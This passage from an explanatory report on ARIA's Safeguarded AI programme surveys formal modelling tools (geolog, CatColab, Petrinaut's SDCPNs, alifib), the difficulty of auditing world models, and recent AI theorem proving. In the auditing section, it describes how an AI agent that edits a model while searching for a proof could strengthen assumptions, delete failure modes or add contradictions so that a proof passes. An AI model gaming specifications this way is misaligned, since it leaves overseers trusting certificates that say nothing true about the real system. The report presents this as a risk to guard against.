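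| Fast, parallel checking close to the AI model | Uses compact tables to check axioms, but has no described parallel checker | Arrange data so that graphics processors can work on them |
| A local copy for each agent, with later synchronisation | Saves data locally, but cannot distribute work across machines | Run geolog inside each program and design formats for disk and network |

The shared fuse illustrates the second requirement. Suppose one agent records that the pump and the valve are independent, while another records in its own copy that a single fuse protects both. A system that merges text files may combine these changes without warning if they are on different lines. Software that meets Ammann's requirement would identify the independence axiom as the source of the conflict.

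It still could not determine which entry to remove. The developers discussed keeping as much of the combined data as possible without breaking an axiom. Here, removing any one of the three entries (the claim of independence, the pump's fuse or the valve's fuse) would restore consistency, but if the fuse is real, only the claim of independence is safe to remove. The developers acknowledged that a merge may have several possible results and may take as much work as the original changes, although separate finished proofs should be easy to combine.

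A search for a proof that two expressions are equal may never end, but once it succeeds and the proof is stored, a computer can replay the rules used in the proof instead of searching again. The developers also considered letting agents save unfinished proofs with a prominent warning. Ammann wanted every theorem in the database to be true, assuming a sound checker and correct axioms, so the software would have to keep unfinished proofs clearly separate from theorems.

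### What works, and what remains to be built

The prototype can define theories, check instances, run the chase and save versions. The project notes from February 2026 describe it as "early production", but the 19 March summary calls it a research and educational tool, unsuitable for production, with only toy examples of Petri nets. The second description is more convincing, given the faulty proof and the lack of distributed execution.

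The main project was also at an early stage in April 2026. Obsidian Systems had a basic web interface for trying it out, but the developers still had to design a language for queries and data entry, and storage formats. When they discussed testing geolog against Soufflé, they noted that they had so far looked only at features that Datalog also has. Standard Datalog doesn't allow "or" or "there exists" in the conclusion of a rule, so they had not yet looked at much of what distinguishes geometric logic.

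Neither version had built-in support for probability or continuous dynamics in the documents from February to April 2026. The prototype's relations are either true or false, and its instances are finite, so it cannot list every possible water level between 0 and 200 centimetres. It could store the equation for the water level as a finite arrangement of symbols, but to prove anything about the curves that satisfy it, somebody would also have to supply rules for reasoning about real numbers.

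Lynch and Dalrymple disagreed about how to do this. Lynch preferred to extend geolog's own logic to handle real numbers, while Dalrymple wanted to try representing other logics as data inside geolog. For example, a proof that (a + b) × c is not negative when a, b and c are not negative applies a rule about addition to a and b, then a rule about multiplication to the result and c. Geolog would store both steps as data and check that each follows its rule and that neither depends on itself.

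Dalrymple's approach could accommodate almost any logic, and he argued that importing certificates from SMT solvers requires that flexibility. But it gives up much of the speed that makes geometric logic attractive. If an agent rewrites an expression, its old proof no longer applies, and copying proofs for every version could take up a huge amount of space. The developers also thought geolog might be best suited to problems about discrete arrangements, such as graphs.

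Dalrymple also suggested storing data as "tensors of ordered semirings", tables whose entries can be added, multiplied and compared. The tables could hold numbers as well as true or false, but that alone would not give correct probabilities. Suppose water can reach a field through either of two gates, each open with probability 0.5. Adding the probabilities gives 1, but the chance that at least one gate is open is 0.75 if the gates are independent and 0.5 if they always open together. Geolog would therefore also need rules about independence.

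The README's only worked example of a certificate is the Petri net solution. To check the draining tank's supermartingale certificate, geolog would need rules for the algebra as well as the general theorem about supermartingales.

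## Which other modelling tools have come out of the programme?

Researchers linked to the programme have also built three tools that run in a web browser. CatColab is a shared notebook for several modelling languages, Petrinaut is an editor for an advanced kind of Petri net, and alifib is a programming language whose programs are diagrams. CatColab and Petrinaut can simulate continuous change and random events, which geolog could not do in early 2026. The tools' developers have not described any way to move a model from one to another.

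### CatColab

The Topos Institute released CatColab in October 2024, just after ARIA's first theory grants began, so Topos probably started the work without that funding. *Introducing CatColab* (Topos Institute, 2024) lists five modelling languages, which Topos calls logics. They include causal loop diagrams, which show what increases or decreases what, and stock-and-flow diagrams, which show how quantities move between stores.

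Topos's posts on the January and March 2026 releases don't mention ARIA, so it is unclear what ARIA has paid for. The clearest connection to ARIA is Owen Lynch, who belongs to two of its theory teams. His type theory, DoubleTT, lets users build one model out of others.

An earlier web tool, ModelCollab, handled only stock-and-flow diagrams, and new features of its underlying software took time to reach users, according to Topos Institute's *Categories for Epidemiology* (2023). CatColab's developers instead define each language as a *double theory*, a short mathematical description of the kinds of thing a model may contain, the kinds of arrow that may connect them, and any operations on them. A talk at the *Second Virtual Workshop on Double Categories* covers the simplest double theories, which have no operations. These include the theory for causal loop diagrams, which has one kind of thing,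 a variable, and arrows that are positive or negative. Chaining two arrows multiplies their signs.

Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026) shows how to build such a diagram from a reusable part:

1. The user creates a model with two variables, Prey and Predator.
2. A positive arrow from Prey to Predator means that more prey feed more predators. A negative arrow back means that more predators eat more prey.
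3. In a second model, the user creates the variables Grass, Rabbits and Foxes.
4. The user imports the first model twice with the command "Instantiate". One copy makes the rabbits prey for the foxes, and the other makes the grass prey for the rabbits.

CatColab can search a model like this for feedback loops. Each copy contains one loop, made of a positive and a negative arrow, so the loop's overall sign is negative and it counteracts change. The signs also show that more foxes indirectly mean more grass, because foxes reduce rabbits and rabbits reduce grass. But signs alone can't show how large an effect is, or whether the populations ever settle down.

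For numbers, the user can draw a stock-and-flow diagram. A simple model of a disease has stocks of susceptible, infectious and recovered people (S, I and R), with one flow for infection and another for recovery. CatColab's mass-action analysis multiplies a constant by the size of each stock that drives a flow:

> S′ = −bSI
>
> I′ = bSI − cI
>
> R′ = cI

Suppose one person in a village of 1,000 is infectious, b is 0.0005 and c is 0.25 per day. The number of infectious people grows as long as bS exceeds c, so it peaks when 500 people are still susceptible. Since March 2026, CatColab has displayed the equations it simulates, which makes a misplaced arrow easier to spot.

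The user can also draw this model as a Petri net and add vaccination without redrawing it. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.5* (2026) imports the original net, then adds a place for vaccinated people and an event that moves people there. The next release let users join stock-and-flow diagrams by sharing stocks, so every logic in CatColab now supports this kind of composition, according to Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026).

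Two other analyses work on Petri nets. One simulates random events that happen to individuals, and its results can differ from those of the equations above. The equations always predict an epidemic in the village, but in the simulation the first infectious person may recover before infecting anyone. With these figures, the disease dies out early in about half of the runs. The other checks whether the net can reach a given arrangement of tokens.

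CatColab can also generate database definitions in SQL. Topos Institute's *CatColab* shows it using other software to simulate swirling fluids. Several people can edit a model together because CatColab synchronises documents with Automerge, a program maintained by the research group Ink & Switch. In *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI*, Ink & Switch expected the ARIA programme to miss some of its goals but planned to deliver useful open-source components regardless.

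CatColab is still unfinished. The March release fixed a bug that could make documents impossible to open, and its README warns users not to store anything critical or sensitive in it. As of 9 November 2026, Topos Institute had announced no release since June.

### Petri nets as a common language

A stochastic dynamic coloured Petri net (SDCPN) is a Petri net in which tokens carry data and the delays between events are random. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed SDCPNs at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory in the early 2000s to estimate the probability of mid-air collisions, which are too rare to measure by observation.

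HASH, a software company founded in 2019, has adopted SDCPNs for Safeguarded AI. With ARIA's support, it built Petrinaut, an open-source tool for drawing and simulating them. On 3 September 2026, the programme's public notebook, ARIA SgAI Notebook (2026), presented SDCPNs as "a common language for complex systems".

The main example in the ARIA SgAI Notebook is a company that keeps its customers' tanks supplied with liquid gas. The first version is a plain Petri net. Tokens represent units of nitrogen, and a tank that can hold 54 units starts with 42. When the level falls to 15, the company orders a load of 12, and at most two loads can be on order, so the tank never gets so full that it vents gas, whatever the sequence of events.

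Checking the plain net also exposes a flaw in a policy where the supplier sends a load after every 8 units the customer draws. If the customer draws 7 units and the other 35 boil off, the tank is empty, the count stays at 7 and no tanker ever comes.

To estimate how often a tank runs dry, HASH gives each event a random delay, and the event with the shortest delay happens next. If, on average, a customer draws 0.80 units an hour, 0.16 units an hour boil off, and a tanker already on its way has a six-hour journey, the probability that the next event is a draw is about 0.71. In this version, two customers share a tanker. One may wait about 19 hours for a delivery (9 for the tanker to reach the other customer, 4 for it to return and 6 for its own delivery), but its last 16 units will run out in about 17 hours.

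The delays follow an exponential distribution, which makes some journeys unrealistically short. About 4% of journeys that should take six hours would take less than 15 minutes.

The next feature, colour, attaches data to tokens. HASH adds a customer who needs oxygen and labels each tanker with the gas it carries, so an oxygen tanker cannot fill an order for nitrogen. Converting one of the two nitrogen tankers into a second oxygen tanker can eliminate the oxygen shortages without enlarging the fleet.

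With continuous change, a single token can carry a tank's level and pressure, which follow differential equations. The tanker's token carries its remaining journey time, which starts at a value drawn from a more realistic distribution and counts down to zero. The model now shows that a fuller tank runs dry less often but wastes more gas, because its pressure rises faster.

An SDCPN's equations can also include random noise. The gas model's equations don't, since its customers draw gas at a constant rate, but those in the notebook's other two examples do.

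One example models a fleet of eight trucks, each represented by a token with 19 pieces of data. Brakes, engine and tyres wear at different rates, and the most worn part determines the chance of a breakdown. Road conditions vary randomly and affect the wear. A planned service takes 5 hours and a repair takes 12, and both need the same two service bays, so the operator has to decide how early to service each truck.

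The truck model also shows why people need to audit models. It prevents a truck from leaving once its driver has reached 9 hours, which HASH describes as the EU limit on continuous driving. In the regulation, 9 hours is the normal daily limit, and drivers must also take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. A schedule without that break could therefore satisfy the rule HASH describes and still be illegal.

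The other example is a semiconductor factory where batches of wafers go through 28 steps on 16 shared chambers. Contamination and calibration errors vary randomly and cause defects that nobody counts until the final inspection. The operator has to weigh the production lost during maintenance against the extra defects and breakdowns that result from delaying it.

The factory model does not allow workers to split a batch and save part of it. This limitation can change which policy looks better, although HASH argues that comparisons between policies remain valid because every scenario has it. For example, if policy A loses 10 batches to contamination and 4 to maintenance, while policy B loses 2 and 10, B looks better, with 12 losses against 14. But if splitting saves half of the contaminated batches, A loses 9 and B loses 11, so A is better.

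### What SDCPNs can guarantee

For a plain net with finitely many states, a computer can check every state and prove, for instance, that a tank never overflows. HASH says that these proofs no longer apply directly once tokens carry continuous quantities, and that extending them is an open research problem. The checks that worked on the first version of the gas model therefore can't be applied directly to the version with more realistic features.

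Petrinaut's simulations can still estimate probabilities. Ordinary simulation would need billions of runs to estimate a one-in-a-billion risk, but SDCPNs allow methods that concentrate on the rare runs relevant to that risk. Such an estimate may be useful, but it is not a proof certificate.

SDCPNs are otherwise very general. According to the ARIA SgAI Notebook, they are equivalent to general stochastic hybrid systems, which can represent almost any physical process under digital control. *Bisimulation Relations Between Automata* (2010) relates several such formalisms, including SDCPNs, through bisimulation, so a proof about a model in one may carry over to another.

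However, an SDCPN has no built-in way to represent uncertainty when the probabilities are unknown. The plain net allows events in any order without giving any order a probability, but adding random delays replaces this nondeterminism with exact rates. Modelling the village's unpredictable water use would therefore require a rate or probability distribution that nobody knows. The examples also leave out ARIA's other requirements. None includes a neural-network controller, and the supplier, the fleet and the factory all follow fixed rules.

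### HASH's supply chains

HASH chose Petri nets partly because of its work on supply chains. HASH announced SAILS in *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025), as a project with Nobuko Yoshida and other Oxford researchers, including David Parker, who co-created PRISM, a tool for verifying systems with random behaviour. ARIA also funds HASH to design the programme's interface for people, in a project called UHURA.

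During 2025, HASH conducted more than 100 interviews with over 80 supply-chain professionals at more than 40 biopharmaceutical companies, according to its *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*. HASH found that much of the reasoning behind decisions existed only in experts' heads, and that spreadsheets filled the gaps between official systems. HASH and its partners translated a library of supply-chain processes into mathematical models and created synthetic data to test them. Without the interviews, company records alone would have left out many of the rules that the models need.

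In an SDCPN, a token could represent a batch of vaccine that moves between a factory, a lorry and a warehouse while its temperature changes continuously. Dei Vilkinsons, HASH's chief executive, lists several rules for an AI system managing such a shipment. For example, it must never deliver a batch that has failed its quality assessment, or do anything that increases the risk of the batch getting too warm or too cold.

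The second rule needs a baseline. If a lorry breaks down in hot weather, every option may be riskier than the original journey, and the rule would forbid them all. Comparing each action with what would happen otherwise makes more sense, but that requires the counterfactual specifications that ARIA left out of its 2024 list.

HASH was running pilots in June 2026, according to the interview in ARIA's *HASH* (2026). Vilkinsons said HASH wanted to work over the following year with companies in fields such as biopharmaceuticals, chemicals, defence and food production.

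### alifib

Amar Hadzihasanovic leads the development of alifib as part of Safeguarded AI. The idea is older than the programme, as Hadzihasanovic and Kessler (2021) were already planning a proof assistant for rewriting diagrams. *Data structures for topologically sound higher-dimensional diagram rewriting* (Hadzihasanovic and Kessler, 2022) then described how a computer could store and handle the diagrams.

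The simplest example in the ARIA SgAI Notebook has one point and two arrows, a and b, which both start and end at that point. Chaining arrows gives words such as "a b a b". A rule called "swap" turns "a b" into "b a", and alifib treats this rule as a two-dimensional surface between the two words.

When a user loads the example, alifib checks that the rule's two sides have matching ends. Here they do, because everything starts and ends at the same point. If "a" instead led from the spring to the tank and "b" led back, the rule would be invalid, because "a b" would start and end at the spring while "b a" would start and end at the tank.

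The user can then start from "a b a b" and choose where to apply the rule. At each step, alifib looks for an exact copy of "a b" inside the current word:

> a b a b → b a a b → b a b a → b b a a

The last word contains no "a b", so no further step is possible. The rule works in only one direction, so a user can't turn "b a" back into "a b". A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step, and alifib joins the accepted steps into a single diagram with the first word at one end and the last at the other. This diagram is a proof that the first word leads to the last, which the user can inspect or reuse in a larger proof.

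The same method works in higher dimensions. To calculate 57 × (12 + 30), alifib produces a diagram of the whole calculation, which ends in 2394. Users can also leave gaps in a proof and fill them by choosing rewriting steps. AI agents can do this too, through a standard interface for software tools, and the kernel checks their steps in the same way.

In an ordinary string diagram, each wire carries its value from one operation to the next exactly once. The false proof that geolog's example accepted used one token twice, so it would be impossible in such a diagram unless the modeller had added an operation for copying tokens.

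Hadzihasanovic argues that alifib can verify what a system did, whereas proofs about programs usually verify only what the system was meant to do. This is true of calculations inside alifib, as long as the kernel and the computer running it work correctly. A controller for a real pump operates outside alifib, so somebody must still show that its behaviour matches the diagram.

As of September 2026, alifib was a working but experimental system, and a paper about it was under review. Hadzihasanovic did not describe any way to give a rewrite a probability or to represent continuous change. Programs in alifib couldn't yet interact with the outside world. He planned to include that ability in a separate language for controlling how rewrites run.

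### Moving a model between the tools

The table compares the tools as their developers described them between January and September 2026.

| | CatColab | SDCPNs in Petrinaut | alifib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Causal loops, stocks and flows, Petri nets, database designs and others | Networks of events with continuously changing data | Discrete systems that change by rewriting |
| Uncertainty | Random simulation of Petri nets | Random delays, outcomes and noise | None described |
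| Proofs | Reachability checks for Petri nets | Exact checks for finite nets, estimates for others | A checked diagram of every run |
| Version control | Synchronised editing, but no branching or merging described | None described | None described |
| Maturity | Version 0.6, unsuitable for critical data | Working demonstration, with company pilots under way | Working experiment |

A plain Petri net would be the easiest model to move between CatColab and Petrinaut, since both support Petri nets. But the same net can behave differently in each. In HASH's gas model, a customer draws 0.80 units an hour whether the tank is full or nearly empty. CatColab's mass-action analysis would multiply that rate by the number of units in the tank, so a half-full tank with 27 units would lose 21.6 units an hour. A file containing the net and its rates would therefore not be enough to move the model, because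 both tools also have to apply the rates in the same way.

A modeller moving the net to alifib would also have to add rules for exchanging neighbouring tokens, because tokens in a Petri net have no order, while alifib treats "a b" and "b a" as different words. The random delays would have no equivalent in alifib.

CatColab's design offers a possible way to translate models between modelling languages, because a mathematical map between two languages' double theories can specify how to translate every model from one to the other. Topos plans to add these translations, which it calls migrations, but they are not yet available even between the languages within CatColab.

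## Can people and AI systems both write and audit these models?

Writing a formal model and judging one are separate abilities. A writer turns informal knowledge, such as a plumber's account of a village waterworks, into equations and axioms. An auditor has to decide whether those equations and axioms describe the same waterworks. AI systems may soon be much faster than people at writing models. Auditing also takes knowledge of the site and of what its users want, much of which has never been written down.

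In a small example from Geolog's prototype, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a README whose Petri net axioms accept a false proof. The axioms look reasonable, so a reader is likely to find the fault only by trying to construct such a proof.

### Why cheap proofs make auditing matter more

Ammann wrote in May 2026 that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". A checker removes the need to trust whoever found the proof, but not the need to trust the statements that the proof starts from.

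Automating proofs may also remove an incidental check on the specification. Engineers who spend months on a proof read the specification many times, and they sometimes notice that it is wrong. If an AI agent returns an accepted proof in a minute, nobody does this rereading.

An agent that can edit the model as well as search for the proof can make the proof easier by strengthening the model's assumptions. If it deleted the valve's failures from the tank's model, an overflow would be impossible in that model. It could also add two assumptions that contradict each other, and then every claim would follow, including false ones. A proof can also be too easy because the specification is weak. If the specification only limits overflows, a controller that never starts the pump meets it but leaves the village without water.

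The proved figure is therefore only part of the risk:

> P(overflow) ≤ P(the model is wrong in a way that matters) + 1/1,000,000

Suppose a large model rests on 500 assumptions, and each still has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong after review. The chance that at least one is wrong is about 39%. Most errors would be harmless, but even if the chance of a harmful error were only 1 in 10,000, that would be a hundred times the 1 in a million figure that the proof establishes.

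### A correct proof about the wrong tank

The tank's original certificate shows that an overflow requires the pump and the valve to fail on the same day. Suppose that an old pipe from a hillside spring also adds 1.5 centimetres of water a minute to the tank in heavy rain, and nobody told the modellers about it. The table shows how fast the level changes once it reaches 180 centimetres, if the villagers draw no water.

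| Pump | Valve | Modelled change per minute | Real change in heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Open | −2 cm | −0.5 cm |
| Stuck on | Open | −1 cm | +0.5 cm |
| Off | Stuck shut | 0 cm | +1.5 cm |
| Stuck on | Stuck shut | +1 cm | +2.5 cm |

Either failure alone now makes the tank overflow, after 40 minutes of rain if the pump is stuck on and after about 13 minutes if the valve is stuck shut. The chance that at least one device fails on a given day is 0.001999, or about 1 in 500, roughly 2,000 times the villagers' limit. As with the shared fuse, the checker still accepts the certificate.

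Leaving a leak out of the model would not undermine this proof, because a leak can only lower the water, but it could undermine a proof about supply. Suppose the tank holds 60 centimetres at midnight, the pump is off for maintenance and nobody draws water. The model predicts 60 centimetres at 6 a.m., but a leak of 0.1 centimetres a minute would leave only 24. An auditor therefore needs to know which claims people will prove with a model before deciding whether it is good enough.

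### The gap between model and reality

No proof can show that a world model matches the world, because a proof only connects formal statements to each other. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made this argument about computers in general. He opened with a false alarm from October 1960, when an American missile-warning station in Greenland reported a Soviet attack. Its radar had picked up the rising moon, which the designers had not allowed for.

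The programme has no way around this objection, but it has three ways of reducing the damage.

One approach is to prove the claim for a set of models instead of a single model. The modeller might allow for an extra inflow of up to w centimetres a minute without knowing its source. The critical case is a stuck valve, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring on its own. With the pump off, the level then rises by up to 1,440w centimetres in a day, and the tank has 20 centimetres of room. The one-in-a-million bound holds only if w is at most 20/1,440, or about 0.014. So the modeller learns that the guarantee depends on almost no other water reaching the tank, and can ask the villagers about that. However, a set of models covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to include, so varying the inflow would not reveal a shared fuse.

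Another check is to keep comparing the model with incoming data after deployment, which ARIA made one of the jobs of TA1.3. When the pump is off and the valve is shut, the water level in the model can stay the same or fall, but not rise. If the sensor shows the real level rising by 5 centimetres, the model is missing something, and a backup controller could take over before anyone has found the spring that is adding the water.

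Monitoring works less well for the leak. The model allows the villagers to draw up to 1 centimetre a minute, so a leak of half a centimetre a minute looks like ordinary use. The two methods conflict here, because the more behaviours a set of models allows, the fewer observations can contradict it. Monitoring wouldn't help much with the fuse either, since the fuse gives no sign of trouble until it blows, and the first evidence of the error might be the overflow.

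The programme also relies on people to revise the models and specifications. For example, an elderly villager may remember the spring pipe. Ammann was also interested in using bargaining methods for the decisions about acceptable risk that TA1.4 covers. These methods combine people's preferences even when they are only partly known. Revision by the people affected suits specifications better than world models. The people downhill have a special authority over how much flood risk they will accept, but their agreement cannot settle whether a spring feeds the tank, which is a question of fact.

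Ammann has suggested that verification might have to settle for consistency instead of correctness in some scientific subjects where the causes are uncertain, such as climate and epidemics. A checker could then establish that the parts of an epidemic model do not contradict one another, which is useful, but it would not bound the number of infections.

Even an accurate model can be matched to the wrong system. A certificate for the tank's neural network covers only one set of parameters, so it no longer applies if an engineer retrains the network. Ammann listed this among the problems to solve before a regulator could rely on a supplier's proof.

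### What TA1.3 funds

TA1.3 is the part of the programme meant to make auditing practical. Ammann wants a small team of people to be able to steer and audit the work of a much larger fleet of AI agents. ARIA offered £14.2 million for TA1.2 and TA1.3 combined. TA1.3 projects were to start in June 2025 and last 30 months, until the end of the programme.

ARIA wanted interfaces for eliciting specifications from different groups and for writing models together with AI assistants. It also wanted experts to be able to correct models, update them when a counterexample turned up, and look through sample histories for anything that seemed wrong. At the 12-month review, a team had to show that it could identify, design and test a small set of such interfaces.

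ARIA chose to measure success by reviews from the programme's own Creators, which is a reasonable way to find out whether the tools are pleasant and useful. But many Creators are mathematicians and computer scientists, so their approval is weak evidence of whether a grid engineer can find a missing inflow. A direct measure would be the share of deliberately inserted errors that a grid engineer catches.

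HASH, the company behind Petrinaut, announced in May 2026 that it leads the area. The programme's public code repository also credited Ink & Switch and the Future of Programming Lab in April 2026.

**Elicitation.** HASH's *Brunch* runs on the user's own computer and uses an AI model to interview the user in several phases, turning a rough project idea into a structured specification. HASH calls it immature and does not yet recommend using it. Its description doesn't mention a formal semantics or a proof checker, so the specification may need more work before a computer can prove that a controller satisfies it.

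**Authoring and comparison.** In April 2026, the repository listed designs in progress for eliciting specifications, getting help from AI agents, extracting models from unstructured documents, joining Petri nets and showing the differences between two versions of a net, with links to follow "shortly". Showing differences could matter a lot for auditing, because someone who has already approved a model would rather check three changed arrows than the whole drawing again. In work on a game engine outside the programme, Ink & Switch found that ordinary version control can break the structure of a scene file so badly that the project no longer opens, and it has been building visual comparisons into the editor.

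Ink & Switch's *Introducing GAIOS* describes a platform where the programme's teams can combine their modelling and simulation tools, share a version history, and control who may open or change a document. Ink & Switch says it was first drawn to the programme by Dalrymple's view that working with untrusted partners requires version control and a reviewable history. An AI agent is one such partner. The history shows who changed an assumption and when, which helps an auditor decide where to look, but someone still has to judge the change.

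Dei Vilkinsons, HASH's chief executive, told ARIA in June 2026 that the hard part was choosing how much to show. A supply chain that people describe as 10 steps may turn out to have 50 steps and 20 branches, and users differ in how much of that detail they need. Ciaran Morinan, HASH's chief technology officer, said people could talk for some time before discovering that they meant completely different things by "model" or "specification". If people building the tools misunderstand each other this way, an engineer and an AI agent will too.

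### Diagrams beside text

A diagram can make a model easier to read without showing the part that matters. In Petrinaut's kind of Petri net, circles and boxes show how things move, while formulas attached to the boxes determine when an event may happen. The *ARIA SgAI Notebook* gives an example of the data on a token: a food product made on 1 June 2026 that expires on 1 September. Its later example of a formula allows a product to go to a customer only if it has more than 365 days left before it expires. Under that rule, the example product could never go to a customer, but the circles and boxes alone would not show this.

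The notebook presents these illustrations separately. If a modeller combined them into one model, the product could never leave the warehouse, because it has only 92 days from the start, but the drawing would still show an arrow from the warehouse to the customer. A warehouse manager who read only the drawing would approve it, but would question the model after watching the stock pile up in a simulation. Sample histories therefore usefully supplement diagrams, at least for errors that show up in ordinary runs. They are less useful for rare errors such as the tank's double failure, which has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing per simulated day.

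### How well AI systems write specifications

Intent formalisation means turning what a person wants into statements that a computer can check a program against. In *Intent formalization* (March 2026), which Ammann put on her reading list, Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research called it a grand challenge for AI-written code. It is the same problem the villagers have with the tank, except that the thing to describe is a program.

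Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues had already described one approach in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024). Their tool, TiCoder, turns a request into small test cases and asks the user whether each one shows the intended behaviour. In a study with 15 programmers, those who used it were significantly more likely to judge AI-written code correctly, and they reported less mental effort. In a separate test with four language models and a simulated user who gave ideal answers, the share of tasks that the models solved at the first attempt rose by about 46 percentage points on average within five questions.

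For the tank, such a question might be "The level is 179 centimetres and the valve is stuck. Should the pump run?" A villager can answer that without reading a formula. But the method depends on asking about the right cases, and a tool with no information about the spring won't generate questions about it.

In *VERINA* (2025), Ye, Yan and colleagues tested specifications directly by giving language models 189 programming tasks and asking for code, a specification and a proof in Lean. They counted a specification as correct only if it accepted the right results and rejected wrong ones, which they judged mainly by testing. In the first version of the paper, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote a correct specification in 51.0% of tasks, correct code in 61.4% and a valid proof in 3.6%, with one attempt each. Much stronger models have appeared since the spring of 2025, so these percentages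 are out of date. The setup also favoured the models, because the tasks were short and clearly described. A specification for a waterworks would be harder to check, because there is no reference answer to compare it with.

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to world models. Its task is to describe an existing computer system in TLA+, a language for specifying systems in which many things happen at once. Automatic tests check whether the description is valid TLA+, runs, matches the real system's recorded behaviour and has the properties it should. The language models of 2025 handled a simple lock much better than Raft, a method for keeping copies of data in agreement across several machines. The comparison with recorded behaviour tests the description against the system itself. Researchers can do this because they can rerun software as often as they like, which they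 can't do with a physical event such as a flood.

### How well people read them

The most direct evidence on human auditing is discouraging. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, to judge rules for an agent playing capture-the-flag on a grid. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for quantities that change over time. Participants had to decide whether the rules would keep the agent out of harm and let it complete its task, and their average accuracy was 45%.

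Participants judged valid specifications more accurately than invalid ones because they tended to approve whatever they were shown. They were also about as confident when wrong as when right, and those who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence. Wrongly approving a specification is the worst kind of error for an auditor, whose main job is to reject bad ones.

The study does not settle the matter for ARIA's tools. Its participants read logical rules about a game, whereas an engineer would read about equipment she knows, perhaps with a diagram, a simulation and an AI assistant to point out odd cases. These aids might help a great deal, but people might also approve models more readily if they mistake a clear drawing or a fluent explanation for a correct one.

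As of late November 2026, there seems to be no published test in which people and AI systems wrote or audited models together in one of the programme's own languages. HASH interviewed supply-chain professionals to collect their knowledge, but has not reported how many errors they could find in the finished models. Researchers could test this without the whole language. They could plant known faults in a Petrinaut model, such as a missing inflow or a shared fuse, and count how many faults engineers find with the text alone, with the diagram, and with an AI assistant.

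## Is a new language needed when AI systems can prove theorems in existing ones?

When ARIA asked for a new language in April 2024, no AI system had yet reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In November 2026, Lean, a proof assistant more than ten years old, accepted AI-written proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis and of security properties of the messaging app Signal. ARIA's theorists now have to show what a new language would add.

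Nobody outside the programme seems to have published this argument against ARIA's language, so the evidence for it comes from what people have done with existing tools.

### What existing tools offer

Lean's main advantage is Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics that began in 2017 and held more than 2.2 million lines by 2026. It already contains some of what ARIA's language would need, such as a theorem by Joseph Doob that can support the draining tank's certificate. The theorem says that if a quantity never goes below zero and never falls on average, its chance of reaching 1 within *n* steps is at most its average value after *n* steps. Applying this to the certificate's function V directly gives the bound on overflow. A Lean user would still have to define the tank and prove the line of algebra about V. If the chance of rain can drop below 1/3, V can fall on average, and the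 user would also need a companion theorem for supermartingales.

For systems with finitely many states, specialised tools often need no proof search. PRISM, the model checker that David Parker helped create, computes probabilities for Markov chains, decision processes and several other kinds of random system. It could find the draining tank's exact chance of overflowing, 7/1023, from a description a few lines long.

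PRISM can also handle some ignorance about probabilities. The twice-tested valve opens with a probability *p* between 0.4 and 0.6. If the modeller makes *p* a named parameter, PRISM returns a formula that gives the correct range, 0.50 to 0.52, for the chance that the two results agree. If the modeller instead gives each step its own range, the second test's probability can depend on the first result, and the bounds widen to 0.40 and 0.60. But PRISM cannot represent an exact water level, and it normally reports a number rather than a certificate that a smaller program could check.

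Engineers also already translate code from other languages into Lean and let AI systems do much of the proving. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes this process for cryptographic code written in the programming language Rust. Tools translate the code into Lean, existing libraries supply the mathematical specifications, and two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, complete the remaining proofs. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes a similar method for the company's cryptographic library. If AI systems can write such translators on demand, a common language may be unnecessary.

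### AI theorem proving in 2025 and 2026

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presented AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that learned by trial and error to find proofs in Lean. It trained on 80 million mathematical statements that a machine had translated into formal language, according to Nature Asia (2025). AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. A later DeepMind system solved nine of 353 open problems, or about 2.5%, according to ABC Color's *AlphaProof Nexus* (October 2026). Two of the nine had been open for more than half a century.

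On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. His proof has 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reported that the non-profit that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in the proof a day after the announcement. Programmers have written Lean's checker in several programming languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others. Nobody could yet read the proof, although Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that month that a human proof was emerging.

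Alpöge did not have to work out how to state the hypothesis because Mathlib already had a definition that experts had reviewed. The checkers began by comparing his statement with it. No reviewed definition exists for a village waterworks, and Lean's checker cannot determine whether a statement means what its author intended, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out. The mathematical results are therefore strong evidence that AI systems can search for proofs in an existing language, but weak evidence that they can write good world models in one.

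### The Signal verification

Google DeepMind's work on Signal comes closer to what ARIA wants. Signal's protocol encrypts messages in Signal, WhatsApp and Google Messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 10 November 2026) reported that AI agents had proved several of the protocol's security properties in Lean. One is forward secrecy, which means a thief who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become secure again after the thief loses access.

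The method resembles Dalrymple's 2024 workflow. A formal description of how an Arm processor executes instructions served as the world model. People and an AI agent wrote the specifications together, other agents searched for proofs without help, and Lean's checker accepted or rejected the proofs. Because the method worked from the compiled program, nobody had to trust the compiler.

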